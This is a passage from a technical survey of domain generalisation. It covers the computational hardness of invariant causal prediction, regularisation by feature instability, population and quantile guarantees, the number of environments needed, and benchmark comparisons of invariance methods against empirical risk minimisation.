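Each training set combined 10,691 unperturbed cells with 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three feature genes. This gave three training sets per target, or 84 in all. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments on the other two feature genes. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by keeping between 10% and 90% of the perturbed cells, starting with those closest to the unperturbed average.

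Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data contained no new directions. Once a third of the test cells came from new directions, both did worse than least squares, the same reversal as in the table above. The new estimator did best in those cases, and its lead over both grew with the share of such cells. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably. Kostin and colleagues set γ = 50 for all three methods and K = 1 for their own, so the comparison does not show how much the result depends on K.

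### Finding an invariant subset is NP-hard

Even if the training environments determine the causal predictor, finding it may take too long, because many invariance methods search through subsets of the features. There are about a million subsets of 20 features and 10³⁰ of 100. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that no algorithm can solve every case of the problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

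They ask whether some subset of features has least-squares coefficients that are the same in two environments and not all zero. The learner receives the exact mean squares and mean products of the features and the target, so there is no sampling error. In the running example the answer is yes, because X₁ alone has coefficient 1 in every hospital.

The proof reduces 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, to this question. A 3SAT problem consists of k clauses, such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₃", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A clause with three different variables is true under seven of their eight possible settings. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven settings in each clause, plus one extra feature, so d = 7k + 1. Two clause features conflict if they belong to the same clause or assign opposite values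 to a variable.

In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, with mean square 1, and each has mean product 1 with the target. Least squares on any subset then gives every feature in it the coefficient 1. The second environment has the following moments:

- Every feature has mean square 5d.
- Two clause features have mean product 1 if they conflict and 0 otherwise.
- The extra feature has mean product 1/2 with every clause feature.
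- The target has mean product 5d + 1/2 with each clause feature and 5d + k/2 with the extra one.

A subset is invariant if coefficients of 1 also solve the least-squares equations here. For a clause feature in the subset, the equation is

5d + (number of conflicts within the subset) + (1/2 if the extra feature is included) = 5d + 1/2.

The number of conflicts is a whole number, so the subset must include the extra feature and have no conflicts. The equation for the extra feature is

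5d + ½ (number of clause features in the subset) = 5d + k/2,

so there must be exactly k clause features. Since they do not conflict, they come from k different clauses and agree on every variable. Together they describe an assignment that makes all the clauses true. Conversely, every such assignment gives an invariant subset.

A fast algorithm for the invariance question would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This makes the question NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

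The construction also preserves the number of solutions. 3SAT remains hard even if at most one assignment works, under a slightly weaker definition of hardness that allows randomised translations. The invariance question is therefore hard in this sense even when the data identify the answer.

### What hardness implies for estimation error

An approximate answer is no easier to find. In the construction, every coefficient of an invariant predictor is 0 or 1, so rounding a close enough approximation gives the exact solution. With a refined construction, Gu and colleagues show that, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below d^(−ε) unless P = NP. The error here is the mean squared difference from the predictions of the nearest invariant predictor, divided by the mean square of the target.

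More data do not remove this barrier, because the problem is hard even when the moments are known exactly. Finding the best subset of variables is also NP-hard in sparse regression, which looks for a predictor with few non-zero coefficients. But there, a fast method called the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, still has a prediction error that shrinks as the sample grows.

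The theorem concerns the hardest cases. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier gradient-based method that performs well in practice, although it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

### Why NegDRO can be fast

NegDRO finds the causal predictor in polynomial time, but Wang and colleagues prove this only for a restricted set of problems. They allow only shift interventions on the features, which leave the mean product of each feature with the causal predictor's error unchanged. For any two environments, it follows that

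difference in E[XY] = (difference in E[XXᵀ]) β.

This system of d linear equations is the one that determined β in Kostin and colleagues' model, now without a reference environment. If the shifts in one environment are larger in every direction than in the other, the system has a unique solution, and β can be computed without searching through subsets. An earlier method, Causal Dantzig, is based on this idea. NegDRO's identification condition ensures that some weighted combination of environments gives a system with a unique solution.

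The 3SAT construction violates the NegDRO theorem's assumption about interventions, so the theorem does not apply to it. For a clause feature outside an invariant subset, the mean of its product with the invariant predictor's error is 1 in the first environment. In the second, the mean is 5d minus the number of conflicts between the feature and the subset. A shift intervention cannot cause this change.

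### A penalty on features with unstable predictions

Gu and colleagues also propose a method, invariance-guided regularisation, that is fast in favourable cases and does not insist on exact invariance. After scaling every feature to have a mean square of 1 in the pooled data, it minimises

½ (average risk over the environments) + γ Σⱼ wⱼ|bⱼ|.

The weight wⱼ measures how unstable feature j is. In the simplest version, one fits the best predictor that uses only this feature, once in each environment and once on the pooled data. The weight is then the root mean square difference between the environment-specific and pooled predictions.

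In the running example with hospitals at s = 0 and s = 2, X₁ has the same coefficient in both, so its weight is zero. The coefficient of X₂ alone is 2/3 in one hospital and 2/5 in the other, which gives a weight of 0.26. On the original scale of X₂, the solution is

b = (1 − 0.516γ)/3 and a = 1 − b,

until b reaches zero at γ ≈ 1.94. The method thus moves in a straight line from the ERM predictor to the causal one and reaches it at a finite γ, whereas DRIG only approaches it.

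When there are several spurious features, the less stable ones tend to drop out first as γ increases. Gu and colleagues give an example with one cause and two effects of the target. The two effects respond equally to the target in the first environment, and both respond more weakly in the second. The effect whose response changes more drops out early, while the other keeps a non-zero coefficient until γ reaches 3.5.

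### The penalty as robust optimisation

For any γ, the solution also minimises the maximum of E[(Y − b · X)²] − E[Y²] over an uncertainty set of all distributions with the same E[XXᵀ] as the pooled data and with each E[XⱼY] within γwⱼ of its pooled value. Maximin effects use the same objective with a different uncertainty set.

The proof maximises bᵀΣb − 2Σⱼ bⱼE[XⱼY], where Σ = E[XXᵀ]. The worst distribution shifts each E[XⱼY] by γwⱼ in the direction that increases this expression, which adds 2γ Σⱼ wⱼ|bⱼ|. The result is twice the original objective, minus a constant.

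Strictly speaking, the limits on E[XⱼY] define a box, though Gu and colleagues describe the set as an ellipse, in contrast to the ball of ordinary DRO. The box has no width for features with stable predictions and is widest for the least stable ones.

This theorem does not cover the laboratory offsets in the running example. An offset changes the mean square of X₂, which the set holds fixed, and leaves E[X₂Y] at 2. The method protects against offsets in this example only because it moves towards the causal predictor.

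### When the method recovers the causal predictor

The simplest weights can fail if the causes are correlated. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₃ + e, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation ρ differs between environments. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 + ρ, which varies between environments, so the method penalises X₁ even though it is a cause. Gu and colleagues therefore define wⱼ as the smallest instability among subsets of at most k features that include feature j. Here k = 2 is enough, because the two causes together have stable coefficients.

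The solution equals the causal predictor for all sufficiently large γ under three conditions:

- The causal predictor's error is uncorrelated with the causes in every environment, which rules out most hidden common causes of the target and its causes.
- Any subset that contains a feature correlated with this error, on average over the environments, has different least-squares coefficients in different environments.
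- Every cause belongs to some subset of at most k features whose coefficients are the same in all environments.

The last condition always holds if k is at least the number of causes, but the number of subsets to check grows roughly as dᵏ. The condition also holds with k = 1 if the causes are uncorrelated in every environment. The hardness theorem still applies, because in the hardest cases k has to grow with the number of features.

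Gu and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 on the daily returns of 100 large American companies. They predicted the return of American Tower or Simon Property Group from the other 99 returns on the same day and all 100 from the day before. Computing the weights for these 199 features requires regressions on 19,900 subsets. They used two 100-day periods as training environments, the next 200 days to choose the settings, and four later 100-day periods as test environments. The table gives the lowest R² over the four test periods, averaged over 100 random subsamples of the training data. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting zero.

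| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularisation | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| PCMCI⁺, a causal discovery method for time series | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression with a lasso penalty | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

The new method was the only one with a positive value for both companies, although it explained little of the variance. All 100 repetitions used the same four test periods, so they show how the results vary with the training sample but not how they would vary in other market conditions.

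## Guarantees for new environments drawn from a population

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a new hospital differs from the training hospitals in a specified way, such as by a limited laboratory offset. A population guarantee instead assumes that training and test environments are random draws from one meta-distribution. In the set-up that Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2011, the learner sees m training environments, with n randomly drawn data points from each. The shifts can take any form, because the learner can estimate from the training environments which shifts are common.

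### Two levels of sampling

In the population where nine hospitals in ten have no laboratory offset and one in ten has s = 10, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten training hospitals has an offset. ERM then learns a = b = 1/2, which has risk 3 at hospitals with an offset. More patients from the same ten hospitals would not change that.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, bound this effect with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of a class of predictors can match random signs. For typical classes it falls as one over the square root of the number of points. The expected value of the largest gap, over all predictors in the class, between average risk in the population and average training risk is at most

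2 · (complexity on mn data points) + 2 · (complexity on m environments),

where the second complexity treats the risk in each environment as a single observation. The bound is therefore of order 1/√(mn) + 1/√m. With 10 hospitals and 1,000 patients in each, this sum is 0.33. Ten times as many patients per hospital reduce it only to 0.32, but twice as many hospitals reduce it to 0.23.

Gouk and colleagues also give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, in which the allowance for chance shrinks with the total number of data points. This version cannot be right when there are few environments. Suppose half the hospitals treat only children and half only adults, and a fixed classifier is right about every child and wrong about every adult. With probability 1/8, three hospitals drawn for training all treat only children. The training error is then zero, but the average error in the population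 is 1/2, however many patients there are. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, avoids this problem by including a separate term, 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), for the draw of environments.

### Averages, quantiles and the worst case

A low average risk can hide a high risk in a few environments. Li and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality to limit how many. For any κ between 0 and 1, a new environment's risk is, with probability at least 1 − κ, at most

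average risk + √((1 − κ)/κ) · (standard deviation of the risk across environments).

The predictor a = b = 1/2 has an average risk of 0.75 in the population above, with a standard deviation of 0.75. With κ = 0.1, the limit is 0.75 + 3 · 0.75 = 3, which equals the risk at the bad hospitals. The causal predictor's risk has a standard deviation of zero, so its average risk of 1 is also its worst-case risk. In general, if a predictor's risk is invariant, a guarantee on its average risk holds in every environment.

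In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) choose the predictor with the lowest q-quantile of risk across environments. In a new environment drawn from the same population, the predictor's risk is at or below this quantile with probability at least q.

In the running example, a larger offset never lowers the risk of any predictor, so the q-quantile of the risk is the risk at the q-quantile of s. Quantile risk minimisation is then DRO over all offsets up to that value, and the population supplies the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose s follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. Its 90% quantile is 4.6 and its 99% quantile is 9.2, which gives the following predictors, all with a = 1 − b:

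| What the predictor minimises | b | Average risk | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.20 | ∞ |
| 90% quantile | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 | ∞ |
| 99% quantile | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | ∞ |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Protecting 99% of hospitals costs 0.10 in average risk. Protecting all of them costs 0.25, because the exponential distribution has no upper limit.

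### Estimating a quantile from few environments

The learner must estimate the quantile from only m training risks. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimate converges for all predictors in a class at once. Its risk level is inaccurate if each environment has too few data points, and the share of environments it covers is inaccurate if there are too few environments. Estimating a high quantile takes many environments, because 100 random draws miss the worst 1% of the population 37% of the time.

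Their algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM), fits a smooth distribution to the training risks, so that some probability lies beyond the highest of them. If the fitted distribution is Gaussian, the objective is

average training risk + z · (standard deviation of the training risks),

where z is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution, such as 2.33 for 99%. Unlike the penalty weight in V-REx, z does not depend on the units of the target.

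With training hospitals at s = 0 and s = 2, the two risks have standard deviation b², and the objective equals the risk at a hospital with s = 1 + z. Protecting hospitals up to s = 8 requires z = 7, which corresponds to a nominal level of about 99.9999999999%. With two environments, q still controls how cautious the predictor is, but it does not correspond to a share of real hospitals.

As q approaches 1, EQRM with suitable smoothing converges to the lowest-risk predictor among those whose risk is invariant. Eastwood and colleagues show that this is the causal predictor if the target is linear in the features, the loss is squared error, the causal predictor's own risk is invariant, and a system of quadratic equations has only one solution. The last condition means that any other linear predictor with equal risks in all training environments has a higher risk than the causal predictor. This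 nearly assumes the conclusion, but it is weaker than the conditions in earlier theorems. In the running example, two hospitals with different offsets satisfy it but fail the identification condition for NegDRO.

On iWildCam, with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, EQRM at q = 0.9 reduced the 90% quantile of the test risk from ERM's 2.73 to 1.81. It also reduced the average from 1.31 to 0.98, which the theory does not predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be unrepresentative or harder than the training ones. A dataset of molecules with over 43,000 test environments gave the expected pattern. At q = 0.99 the average risk was slightly above ERM's, at 0.053 against 0.051, but the highest risk fell from 16.0 to 7.2. (The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on the molecules repeat those for iWildCam, so only the comparison with ERM is usable.)

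### The domain shattering dimension

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* studies how many environments a learner needs so that its classifier's error exceeds a threshold τ in only a small share of the population. This number depends on a quantity that resembles the VC dimension, the classic measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

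In the new definition, environments replace inputs, and "low error" and "high error" replace the labels. A set of environments is shattered at threshold τ with margin α if, however the set is split into two groups, some classifier in the class has error below τ − α in every environment of one group and above τ in every environment of the other. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest shattered set.

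In a small example adapted from the paper, τ = 40%, α = 5% and the class contains two classifiers. Classifier A has an error of 30% in every hospital. Classifier B makes no errors in half of the hospitals and has an error of 50% in the rest. A single hospital where B has 50% error is shattered, because A's error there is below τ and B's is above it. Shattering two hospitals would take four classifiers, so d = 1.

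ERM on data from many hospitals selects B, whose average error is 25%. The paper's algorithm, which is group DRO for the error rate, selects A if at least one training hospital is of the kind where B fails. With five training hospitals, the chance that none is of that kind is 1/32.

The general upper bound assumes that some classifier in the class has error comfortably below τ − α in every environment of the population, and that the learner can estimate the training errors accurately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments where the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ is then at most of order

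(d log² m + log(1/δ))/m.

Group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training environments, but the method still has a guarantee for most new environments drawn from the population. This guarantee requires no assumptions about causes or distances.

In the proof, a classifier is bad in an environment if its error there exceeds τ. The chosen classifier has error below τ − α in every training environment. If m more environments were drawn, a classifier that is bad in a large share of the population would probably be bad in many of them. A random split of all 2m environments would rarely put every environment where it is bad in the second half. The dimension d limits how many patterns of low and high error the class can produce on 2m environments, so the probability of such a split stays small even when summed over all patterns.

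Suppose there are 1,000 candidate classifiers and the learner knows their errors in every training hospital. A classifier that has high error in more than 10% of the population's hospitals has low error in all m training hospitals with probability at most 0.9ᵐ. The probability that at least one such classifier does so is therefore at most 1,000 · 0.9ᵐ, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 94. For a share of 5%, m is 194. Halving the share roughly doubles the number of hospitals needed, whereas halving the gap in average risk quadruples it.

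### Why fewer environments are not enough

The lower bound nearly matches the upper bound. For any algorithm, some population leaves a bad share of at least order (d + log(1/δ))/m, provided the threshold is slightly below τ and the family of possible environments includes a few extra ones. Without the extra environments, the result could fail. For example, if every hospital saw entirely different kinds of patients, a learner that knew the family in advance could use the best rule for each kind and would need no data.

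The proof gives most of the probability to an environment where every classifier is correct, and divides the rest equally among d shattered environments. A coin toss decides whether each of these appears in its original form or in a version with reversed labels, mixed with easy cases. No classifier has low error in both versions, so the learner can only guess about the environments it has not seen.

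The domain shattering dimension d is at most of order (VC dimension) · log(1/α), and can be much smaller if the environments are similar. Suppose they fall into N clusters, and within each cluster no classifier's error differs from its error at the centre by more than α/2. An error below τ − α in one environment then implies an error below τ in any other from the same cluster, so two environments from the same cluster cannot both belong to a shattered set, and d ≤ N. A representation that makes environments more similar can therefore reduce the number of environments needed, as long as it still allows a classifier with low error everywhere. Environments are similar in this sense when each classifier has similar error rates in them, which matching the features without regard to the labels does not guarantee.

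### Environments chosen by an adversary

If the training hospitals are all research centres and the new one is a rural clinic, they are hardly random draws from one population. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, let an adversary choose both the training environments and the test environment. No algorithm can then guarantee a low test error, so they compare the learner with all classifiers in the class whose error is at most β in every training environment. The learner's test error may exceed that of the worst of these classifiers by at most ε. This guarantee permits a high error at the clinic unless the training environments are informative enough that every classifier in the comparison does well there.

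This approach needs some classifier with error at most α < β in every training environment, where α is now an error rate and not a margin. If v is the VC dimension, the number of labelled examples required in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

m · β(v + log(1/δ))/(β − α)².

The factor m arises because each environment may be the only one in which certain classifiers do badly. In the hardest case, each environment has its own set of classifiers that do slightly too badly there but well everywhere else, and only one classifier does well in all environments. Finding that classifier requires enough data from each environment separately.

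A relaxed benchmark set also includes classifiers that exceed β in at most a small share of the training environments. This replaces the factor m with one divided by that share, because the learner can sample some of the environments and ignore the others. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and v = 100, and ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the log(1/δ) term, the strict version needs about 200,000 examples for 100 hospitals and 2 million for 1,000. If the share is 5%, the relaxed version needs about 40,000 in both cases.

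Dwork and colleagues apply the relaxed version to environments drawn from a population. There it reduces the number of labelled examples needed but not the number of environments, which must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. They also show that labelled patients from the clinic do not reduce the worst-case amount of training data needed until the clinic's sample is nearly large enough to learn from on its own, at about (v + log(1/δ))/ε² patients.

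### Invariance and the number of environments

None of these bounds rewards a learner directly for having an invariant representation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, prove one that does. Their reference distribution ν is the average of the feature distributions over the whole population. For an environment e, let wₑ be the density of its features divided by the density under ν, and let C be the highest value of E_ν[wₑ²] over all the environments that the guarantee covers. They define the invariance of the representation as

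I = 1/√(C − 1).

C − 1 is the largest χ²-divergence of any environment from the reference ν. So the environments lie in a χ²-ball of radius 1/I² around ν, and the ball shrinks as invariance increases. For example, suppose the features fall into two regions that are equally likely under ν, and environments differ only in how often each region occurs. If the regions have frequencies of 90% and 10% in some environments and the reverse in others, I = 1.25. I rises to 5 if the frequencies are 60% and 40%, and to 10 if they are 55% and 45%, again reversed in the other environments.

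The bound also depends on K, a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space together with ν. For a Gaussian distribution in ordinary flat space, K is one divided by the largest variance, so a high K means that the features lie close together. With the constants from the proof, the allowance for the random draw of environments is

6√(ln(2/δ)/(m I² K)).

The proof bounds how much the gap between population risk and training risk can change when one training environment is replaced. It assumes that the difference in risk between two environments is at most the Wasserstein distance between their features. A known inequality for spaces with positive curvature bounds each environment's distance from ν by √(2 · KL divergence/K), and the KL divergence is at most C − 1 = 1/I². One replacement therefore changes the gap by at most 2√2/(m I √K), and a standard inequality for functions of independent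 draws completes the proof.

Doubling the invariance has the same effect on this term as four times as many environments. The table shows its value for K = 1 and δ = 0.05, next to the corresponding term from Li and colleagues, which ignores invariance:

| Invariance | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1.25 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| I = 5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
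| I = 10 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Term without invariance | 1.29 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The new term is smaller than the old one only if I√K exceeds 2.83. The full bound also includes complexity terms and a term that depends on the number of data points per environment.

This result bounds the difference between training risk and average risk in the population, so it does not favour invariance regardless of training risk. An almost constant representation has very high invariance but also a high training risk. The theorem also assumes that the same rule assigns labels to features in every environment. It does not apply to the example of Zhao and colleagues, where an encoder maps two intervals onto each other, because the features match perfectly but the rule is reversed. A learner also gains little by shrinking all the features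 to raise K, because the classifier would have to become steeper to make the same predictions, and the assumption about Wasserstein distance limits its steepness.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of curvature by training encoders whose features lie on spheres. Smaller spheres, which have higher curvature, mostly gave a smaller gap between test and training error on three image datasets. The experiment did not vary the invariance, and a smaller gap does not imply a lower test error.

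### From variation in training to variation elsewhere

C is a maximum over all the environments that the guarantee covers, so the training environments alone do not determine it. In 2021, Ye, Xie and colleagues proposed assuming a link between variation in the training environments and variation in all environments. They measure a feature's variation, meaning how much its distribution for a given label differs between environments, and its informativeness, meaning how well it separates the labels. They assume that if a sufficiently informative feature has variation v across the training environments, its variation across all environments is at most s(v), where s is called an expansion function. They require s(0) = 0, so a sufficiently informative feature that does not vary in training is assumed not to vary anywhere. Given such a function, they bound the error in unseen environments.

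The framework does not require random draws of environments, but it assumes that an expansion function exists, which is a strong assumption that the training data cannot confirm. The assumption fails in the example where all the training hospitals share the same equation for X₁ and a new hospital shifts X₁. The distribution of X₁ given Y does not vary in training but changes at the new hospital, so no expansion function exists. Wang and colleagues criticise the resulting bound as hard to interpret and of little practical use.

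### When no method can do much better than ERM

The upper bound of Gouk and colleagues implies that ERM's average risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by at most order 1/√(mn) + 1/√m. They also prove that, for classification under covariate shift, every algorithm has excess risk of at least this order on some population. This lower bound still holds if the environments must lie within a fixed distance of one another, or must all have the same range of inputs.

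Although the two bounds are of the same order, they differ by a factor of about ten if the complexity of the class falls exactly as one over the square root of the number of points. The lower bound concerns the hardest population, so a method that uses correct knowledge of the causal structure can do better on populations with that structure. Both bounds concern average risk, so ERM can be nearly optimal by this standard and still have infinite worst-case risk, as in the example with exponentially distributed offsets.

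Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that environments are drawn from a population. They study a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, and an adversary then chooses a mixture of fixed environments on which to evaluate it. The learner sees the mixture and can retrain before the next round. The learner's regret is its total risk minus that of the single predictor that would have been best over all rounds.

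If the loss is strongly convex and the learner observes each distribution exactly, ERM on all previous rounds is minimax optimal, meaning no algorithm guarantees a regret of lower order. If the adversary can also use negative weights, as in risk extrapolation, a noisy version of ERM is optimal. Rosenfeld and colleagues find that this extrapolation needs little more data than interpolation but is exponentially harder to compute.

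A learner with lower regret can have a higher worst-case risk. If the adversary alternates between hospitals with s = 0 and s = 2, ERM approaches b = 1/3, with an average risk of 0.667 per round. A learner that always used the group DRO solution, b = 1/4, would have an average risk of 0.688, so its regret would grow by about 0.02 per round. But its risk would never exceed 0.75, while ERM's reaches 0.78 at the hospital with s = 2.

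## Tests on benchmarks and tabular data

On real data, nobody knows in advance whether the assumptions behind a guarantee hold. Researchers therefore train each method on some environments, test it on another, and compare the results with those of ERM.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed because earlier comparisons had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules. The first version contained seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and each choice of test environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

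Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three rules for choosing among the settings. The first uses validation data from the training environments, which makes sense if the test distribution is similar. The second holds out each training environment in turn, which suits environments drawn from one population. The third uses validation data from the test environment, so they do not accept it as a valid benchmark method. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments.

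| Method | Validation on training environments | Holding out training environments | Validation on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

Under every rule, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the two were compared, probably because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

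IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 70.2% and ERM's was 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. With the first rule, both had about 52% accuracy on Colored MNIST, because settings that rely on colour score better on the validation data when the test environment has reversed colours.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other datasets, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. This is covariate shift, under which a flexible ERM predictor is optimal within the training range. Cartoons lie outside the range of photos, so this argument does not apply to them, but IRM and group DRO have no guarantee there either.

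### Comparisons up to 2026

*ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning of ERM further and outperformed the specialised methods of its time on DomainBed. More recent results are mixed. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM, 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM. Some invariance penalties therefore beat ERM there, since Fishr penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients. SAGM looks for parameters around which the loss is flat, and does not aim at invariance. IRM also had a lower minimum accuracy over the four test environments than ERM, at 71.1% compared with 76.0%.

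*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 7,402 networks trained on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. It concludes that eight specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM, but the results vary more than that suggests. On kitchen videos with sound, the best method had 64.9% accuracy, against 59.8% for ERM, and on motor faults the best had 78.2%, against 69.9%. For sentiment analysis, the lead was only one point. The best method on the kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below ERM, so someone with a new task would not know which method to pick. JAT, which trains against a discriminator as DANN does, gained 3.2 points on the kitchen videos and 1.0 on motor faults.

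*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective significantly better than ERM overall. Several were significantly worse in one of its two settings.

Even large studies often cannot establish small differences. In the 384 runs of *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), the full version of the new method did worse than ERM on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The p-value was still 0.125, the lowest a two-sided sign test can give with four datasets. After correction for multiple tests, it was 0.25.

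As of late 2026, none of IRM, group DRO and DANN consistently outperforms tuned ERM on general benchmarks. The best real-data results for methods with a worst-case theorem come from the single-cell experiments, where biologists created the shifts by intervention.

### Large pretrained models

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP can classify images without further training, by comparing each image with a text description of each class. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM on the features of a large CLIP model reached 98.6% accuracy on PACS. Information about the environment helped mid-sized models but made little difference to the largest ones.

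PACS may not test such a model on new environments, because the pretraining data may already contain cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites an experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP on natural images alone. CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift then fell to roughly the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photos.

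Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to the correct class description before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the training environments, accuracy was close to perfect for well-matched images and could be almost zero for poorly matched ones. They used this measure to split five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images. All the methods they tested performed badly on the poorly matched images, and recent methods did no better there than older ones. On the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the test environment. High average scores therefore depend heavily on what CLIP had learned before anyone applied a generalisation method.

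Matching features across environments can also damage what CLIP has learned. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On the most extreme shifts, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that specialised methods remain essential, because its own method averaged 70.9% on five datasets, compared with 62.5% for CLIP without fine-tuning. But that gap includes any gain that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) makes the more relevant comparison by adding its method to ERM fine-tuning, which raised the average over three datasets from 77.0% to 78.1%.

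### Causal features in tabular data

A poor result for IRM might only mean that it failed to find the causal features. To test the features directly, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to decide which features cause the target.

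The strict selection contains only features that almost certainly affect the target and that the target is unlikely to affect. For diabetes, these are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider selection adds "arguably causal" features such as diet and body weight, which diabetes can also influence. Both selections exclude high blood pressure because it is more plausibly an effect of diabetes.

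In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training and the new environments. In seven tasks, models trained on only the strictly causal features did little more than predict the most common label. In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

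The causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between environments when the model used all the features than when it used only the strictly causal ones. The drop was smaller with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common label.

Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not contradict the theory. The causal predictor's guarantee requires the features to include all the causes, and it concerns the worst case over unlimited interventions, not one environment with a mild shift. But unlimited interventions were the wrong uncertainty set for these 16 tasks, since protecting against them lowered accuracy without any benefit in the new environments.

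As a possible explanation, Nastl and Hardt observe that the same classifier is best in every environment if the environments are reweightings of one another. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, which is again covariate shift, but weights that also depend on the label can change the best classifier.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by re-examining the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many features classified as causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most. For many non-causal features this relation hardly changed, so a model with all the features could safely use the non-causal ones. They conclude that either the classification was wrong or there were hidden common causes. A genuine cause can also look unstable when examined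 on its own if its correlation with another cause changes, as in Gu and colleagues' example.

They also simulated a case where causal features do better:

y = ax + s b · r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r contains the other features, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 at test. If r has mean zero and is independent of x, and b · r has variance v, the model with all the features has risk 1 + 4v at test, and the model with x alone has risk 1 + v. As written, though, r also helps to generate y, so the simulation shows the danger of unstable features without showing that the causal ones are stable. The reply thus supports Nastl and Hardt's conclusion that the assumptions fail on these datasets, while rejecting the inference that causal knowledge is useless.

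### Differences among the training environments

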